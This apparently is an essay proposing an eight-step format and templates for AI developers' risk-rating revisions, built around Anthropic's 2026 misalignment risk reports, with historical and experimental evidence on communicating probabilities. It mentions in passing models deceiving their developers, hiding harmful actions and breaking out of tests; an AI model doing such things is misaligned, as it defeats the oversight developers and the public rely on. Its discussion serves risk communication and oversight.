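Under a 2009 European Union regulation, a credit-rating agency that changes its method must disclose which ratings the change is likely to affect, keep those ratings under observation, and review them within six months. Investors can then tell whether a rating changed because the company is in trouble or because the agency revised its method.

### Eight steps

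These rules, together with the mistakes that readers and reporters made in 2026, suggest the following procedure.

1. Restate the event, the period and the systems covered, and point out anything that differs from last time. In August, Anthropic rated the danger that a model might tamper with an organization's systems "in a way that raises the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes". The phrase comes from the definition quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The definition has no end date, and unlike February's it leaves out honest mistakes. A developer that narrows a definition should rate the risk once under each version.

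2. Give the old and new words with their numerical ranges in the same sentence, because few readers look up a table. Add the factor by which the risk has changed. An assessor may not know whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% and still be fairly sure that it has doubled, because most of what she doesn't know affects both ratings equally. If she prints only "0.01–1%" and then "0.02–2%", readers will see two nearly identical ranges and may conclude that nothing happened.

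3. Divide the change among the six possible reasons (an incident, a new model, changed safeguards, greater uncertainty, a new scale and a correction), because each should move readers by a different amount.

4. State which past ratings have changed, whether they were wrong from the start or only look too low in hindsight. If none has changed, the developer should write "none", since readers can't tell silence from an oversight.

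5. Report confidence in its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires, and give a reason. The 2019 paper that ODNI released has a model for this: the analyst writes that an invasion will probably happen, and then, "We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because". If the range already allows for the doubt, the developer should mention that too, or careful readers will add the doubt a second time. Serious disagreement among staff belongs here as well.

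6. List the incidents considered and the incidents left out, with dates. The developer should also describe how it searched. Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident at first because its automated search had missed one batch of transcripts.

7. Name the findings that would lower the rating and the findings that would raise it. Where appropriate, ICD 203 asks analysts for indicators that would alter their judgments. If Anthropic had done this in August, readers could have interpreted the "low" that was still there in November. Both directions matter, because a developer that expects its estimate to fall should lower it now. At least one of the findings should come from outsiders. Mowshowitz points out that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage it.

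8. Number and date the scale. If the scale has changed, rate the current evidence on both versions. An American intelligence estimate of the Soviet space program in 1983 defined "very low" as a probability below 10%, so the phrase can't be left to explain itself. Mowshowitz argues that developers should need much stronger reasons for changing a rule when an event is about to test it, and the same applies to changing a scale just before a rating would cross a line.

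The sixth step is harder than it looks because a developer can know about an incident before it has analyzed it. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the British government test when it published its report. The list therefore needs three categories: incidents the developer has analyzed, incidents it knows about but hasn't analyzed, and incidents it learned of after the cutoff.

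The list should also include other companies' incidents if they influenced the rating. Anthropic became less confident in one of its supporting claims after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz traces that hack to failures at OpenAI. If the notice left out the hack, a reader who was already more worried because of it could count it again when reading Anthropic's notice.

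### Dividing the change

For the third step, an assessor can start from the old rating and change one thing at a time. The numbers in this example are invented, and the old published risk is set to 1.

| Change | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the published rating | none | 1.0 |
| Correct mistakes in the old rating | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add what the incident revealed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Replace the old model with the new one | 1.2 | 1.8 |
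| Count the new safeguards | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Allow for doubt about the method | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A scale change has no row because it can alter the word but not the risk.

The developer would announce that its estimate has nearly tripled. But if the old model shared the weakness that the incident revealed, and the doubt about the method applies equally to last year's evidence, the developer should now put last year's risk at 1.5 × 2.0, or 3.0. By its current estimates, the risk has fallen slightly, from 3.0 to 2.7, even though the published verbal rating goes up. A reader who wants to know whether the world has become more dangerous needs the revised figure for last year, which a single word can't convey.

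The factors can depend on the order of the rows. For instance, if new safeguards block most of the attacks that only the new model can carry out, they will look more useful when listed after the model change than before it. A developer should use one order and publish it. If it can't estimate the factors, ranking the reasons is still better than listing them. "Mostly doubt about our method, partly the incident" would have kept Axios' readers from thinking that the incidents alone explained the August rating.

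### Two templates

An incident-driven notice could follow this pattern:

> We have raised our rating of [event] over [period] from [old word] ([old range]) to [new word] ([new range]), about [factor] times as high. The rating covers the same systems as before: [systems]. We raised it because of [incident], which happened on [date] and which we disclosed on [date]. The incident revealed [weakness], which has existed since [date]. We would now rate the risk in [earlier report] as [word] ([range]). We also considered [incidents]. We have not yet analyzed [incidents]. Our search covered [records] and would have missed [gap]. We have [level] confidence in this rating because [reason]. We will lower it when [repair, and evidence that the repair works]. We will raise it if [finding].

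A model-driven notice needs different blanks:

> We have started using [new model]. We rate its risk of [event] over [period] as [word] ([range]). Our rating of [old model], which [is still in use / we have withdrawn], remains [word] ([range]), and we are not changing our earlier ratings. The new model can [ability], which the old one could not, so we changed [safeguards]. We rely on tests of the new model for [claims] and on experience with the old one for [claims]. We have [level] confidence in the new rating because we have observed the new model for only [time]. We will review the rating after [amount of use], lower it if [finding] and raise it if [finding].

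The incident template mainly covers the past. Readers already rely on the same system, so they need to know how long it has had the weakness and whether the developer would have noticed earlier incidents. The rating should come down once somebody has repaired the weakness and shown that the repair works.

In a model-driven revision, the notice needs current ratings for both models side by side, because the old model hasn't become more dangerous. A hospital that still uses the old model shouldn't change its plans because of the new one. No repair will lower the new model's rating, since nothing is broken, so readers need a record of how that model performs in use. They also need to know which arguments the developer has carried over from the old model, since a good record with one model can make people too optimistic about the next.

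Using the wrong template would mislead people. If a developer used the incident template to announce a more capable model, customers on the old model would think they had been at risk all along. If it used the model template to describe an incident, they would think the problem didn't concern them.

When Anthropic rated Claude Mythos Preview in April, it wrote about half of a model-driven notice. It gave the direction of the change and a reason, but not the size or a new rating for the older models. The August revision needed parts of both templates because Anthropic gave incidents as its reason, but the main models had also changed since February. Customers still using Opus 4.6 couldn't tell whether their risk was now "low" too.

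### The August notice, rewritten

This version follows the eight steps. Anthropic published none of the figures marked as invented.

> We have raised our misalignment risk rating from "very low" (0.03–0.3% [invented]) to "low" (0.1–1% [invented]), where the percentages are the chance that deliberate harmful actions by our models lead to a catastrophe within ten years [invented]. February's rating covered mainly Opus 4.6. This one covers mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, and excludes honest mistakes. We considered the three incidents we disclosed on July 30 and the one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, but we have not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts. The risk is about three times as high [invented], which is the product of a factor of 2 for doubt about our argument, 1.25 for the incidents and 1.2 for the newer models [all invented]. We have not reassessed February's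 risk. Our confidence is low, and senior staff disagreed about this change. We will return to "very low" if outside reviewers find no new weakness, and raise the rating further if they find that our models can hide harmful actions. This rating uses version 1 of our scale.

The confidence level, the conditions for moving the rating and the version number are invented too. The rest comes from what Anthropic disclosed or what others reported about the August chapter.

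The notice gives a probability, whereas Anthropic rates expected harm. Counting only catastrophes fixes the severity, so the developer can give a percentage that readers understand, but the notice would need to define "catastrophe". A company that can't defend a range could leave out the percentages and keep everything else. Readers would still learn that the main models had changed, that most of the increase came from uncertainty, and that Anthropic had not yet studied one of the incidents behind the new rating.

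### When the incident comes before the rating

Incident reports will increasingly arrive before any new rating. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report only every three to six months.

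Suppose a developer learned on July 28 of an incident that both laws covered. It would have to report the incident by July 31 under New York's rule and by August 12 under California's. A rating published on August 14, like Anthropic's, would come after both deadlines.

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office publishes only anonymized totals once a year. The law's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers outside of tests, so the incidents of July 2026 probably fell outside it. The public learned of them because Anthropic and the British testers chose to publish. Still, once officials have a report, a developer has a good reason to announce the incident before somebody else does.

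For days or months, then, readers may know about an incident while the old rating still stands. Some will assume that the rating already takes the incident into account, and others will make their own adjustment and then adjust again when the new rating appears. A developer can prevent both mistakes with a temporary flag, much as S&P does when it puts a borrower on its CreditWatch list:

> Our rating of "very low" dates from February and does not account for this incident. We are reviewing the rating and will publish the result by [date].

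When the developer publishes the new rating, it should give the date it disclosed the incident and list what it has learned since. A reader who followed the news in July would then know that only the later findings, and the developer's judgment of them, are new to her.

A 72-hour report will often be wrong in its details, so the flag shouldn't include a provisional rating. A developer that published one so early would probably have to correct it, and readers would then have two revisions to interpret. But if an incident is so serious that people need to act at once, the developer should publish its best estimate while the review continues, as S&P does in urgent cases.

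### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

Many assessors object that a number suggests more knowledge than they have. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tested this objection in 1976. Senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague phrases in intelligence reports, and General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could.

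From January 1976, analysts put percentages on the judgments in selected reports and added a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers for their opinion. Most of the 128 who replied favored the percentages and thought the figures had increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgment. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency began putting percentages on all major judgments in one of its main series and dropped the letters. The practice lasted at least until August 1977.

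The survey is weaker support than it sounds. Only 17% of the readers replied, and a majority of those 128 people could be as few as 65, or under 9% of those asked. A CIA research center interviewed 97 consumers and producers of intelligence for a study published in April 1977. The interviewees seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", and none mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

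Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the practice ended, but he thinks one of the main causes was that the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts warned that a percentage could make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote reports at the agency in that period, thought the percentages didn't always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments came true.

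A range such as "0.1–1%" addresses most of the first worry because it doesn't look like a measurement. The lack of a track record is more serious for AI developers, who hope never to observe the event they are rating. But they could publish probabilities for smaller events that others can check. When Anthropic announced three incidents in July, it could have estimated the chance that a wider search would find a fourth. By September, readers could have compared that forecast with the result. Twenty such forecasts would begin to show whether readers can trust the company's use of "unlikely".

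The readers' indifference to the letters also supports giving a reason for the confidence level. A reader who sees "Low confidence, because we haven't read the transcripts" knows what to wait for, unlike a reader who sees only a "C".

### Doubt, surprise and credibility

Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust in developers less than they fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments used facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

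That is an argument for printing the range instead of using phrases like "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", as Anthropic did in February. But the experiments were about estimated facts, such as the number of migrants. None of them tested whether people would trust a company's rating of the danger of its own product, which readers have more reason to doubt.

An assessor can lose credibility when an event she called "unlikely" takes place. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) compared forecasts given in words, in single figures, in ranges, and in words and figures together. Forecasters lost the least credibility when their forecasts had been numerical, and a range worked as well as a single figure. This may be because readers take "20%" to mean that the event will happen one time in five, but take "unlikely" to mean that it won't happen.

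This result probably doesn't extend to catastrophes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a forecaster's method is badly wrong. The forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, but the true chance is 50% if the method is bad. If the event happens, the reader should raise her 10% to about 22%. If the two chances are instead 0.1% and 5%, she should raise it to about 85%. No format could or should protect a developer's credibility after that. Numbers may still help after lesser events, such as a model breaking out of a test, if the developer gave probabilities for those as well.

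### Alarm, lawsuits and the price of candor

For small risks, words can be more alarming than numbers. The students and doctors who took a "low" medical risk to mean 5–10% would find "low (0.1–1%)" reassuring. The same range would shock people who had taken "very low" to mean practically zero, but the shock would be justified, because a 0.1–1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people means 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths.

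Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, is a better objection. A journalist or regulator who reads "0.1–1%" may never consider 5%, even though the developer has an incentive to prefer the lower figure. The developer can reduce this effect by publishing an outside reviewer's range next to its own, as long as the reviewer chose hers before seeing the developer's.

Lawyers will worry that a plaintiff could quote the number. A company that published a 1% risk of catastrophe and carried on would struggle to defend itself to a jury. However, SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a vague reassurance is also legally risky. Courts can order a company to hand over its internal estimates, and a published range would be easier to defend than a lower one that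 staff emails contradicted.

The best evidence on disclosure comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about medical errors and offer them compensation. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that the monthly rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. They caution that the study can't show that disclosure caused the drop, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The hospitals could also identify and compensate patients, whereas a developer that admits to a higher risk of catastrophe has nobody to compensate yet. The comparison therefore shows only that candor doesn't always bring more lawsuits.

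Press coverage does seem to penalize candor. Axios put rising risks in its headline, and The Next Web led with the missing bioweapon filters. A competitor that publishes no risk rating can't get a headline about raising it. Specialists may be more forgiving. Mowshowitz, who had once been skeptical of periodic risk reports, had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones in this report, so learning about them did little to lower his opinion of the company. But one well-informed blogger's reaction doesn't make up for a week of bad headlines, and a notice can't remove the disadvantage of being the only company to publish one. If several developers used the same template on the same schedule, a single revision would stand out less.

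### An experiment that nobody has run

No experiment has tested notices like these for AI risk. The studies of ranges, trust and trends covered topics such as medicine, climate and intelligence.

Researchers could invent an AI developer and decide in advance how large its risk was, how it had changed and why, so that every question had a right answer. Participants would first read the old rating and give a probability. Each would then see one of four announcements:

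- the new word alone
- the new word and a one-sentence reason, as in most news stories
- a full notice without numbers
- a full notice with numbers

The cause would be an incident for half of each group and a new model for the other half. Half of the people in the incident groups would read a news story about the incident before seeing the announcement.

Participants would then give a new probability, estimate what the risk was a year earlier, name the main reason for the change, and guess the next rating. The most interesting comparison would be between people who had already read about the incident and people who hadn't. If the full notice works, the first group should change their probabilities less when the new rating appears, because they have already taken the incident into account. Everyone would also rate the developer's honesty, once after the announcement and once after a second,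 smaller incident.

If 40% of the people who saw one announcement could name the right reason, and 50% of those who saw another could, researchers would need about 390 people per announcement, or roughly 1,560 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing for double counting would require more people because it compares differences between smaller groups.

Researchers could give the same materials to journalists, who would each write a headline, and to AI models, which would each write a summary for a busy official. They could then check whether the headlines and summaries included the reason for the change.

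The results could also count against the full notice. If people who read one sentence of explanation did as well as those who read the whole page, developers should publish the sentence and move the rest to an appendix. If the numbers lowered trust without helping anyone understand the change, there would be much less reason to print them.
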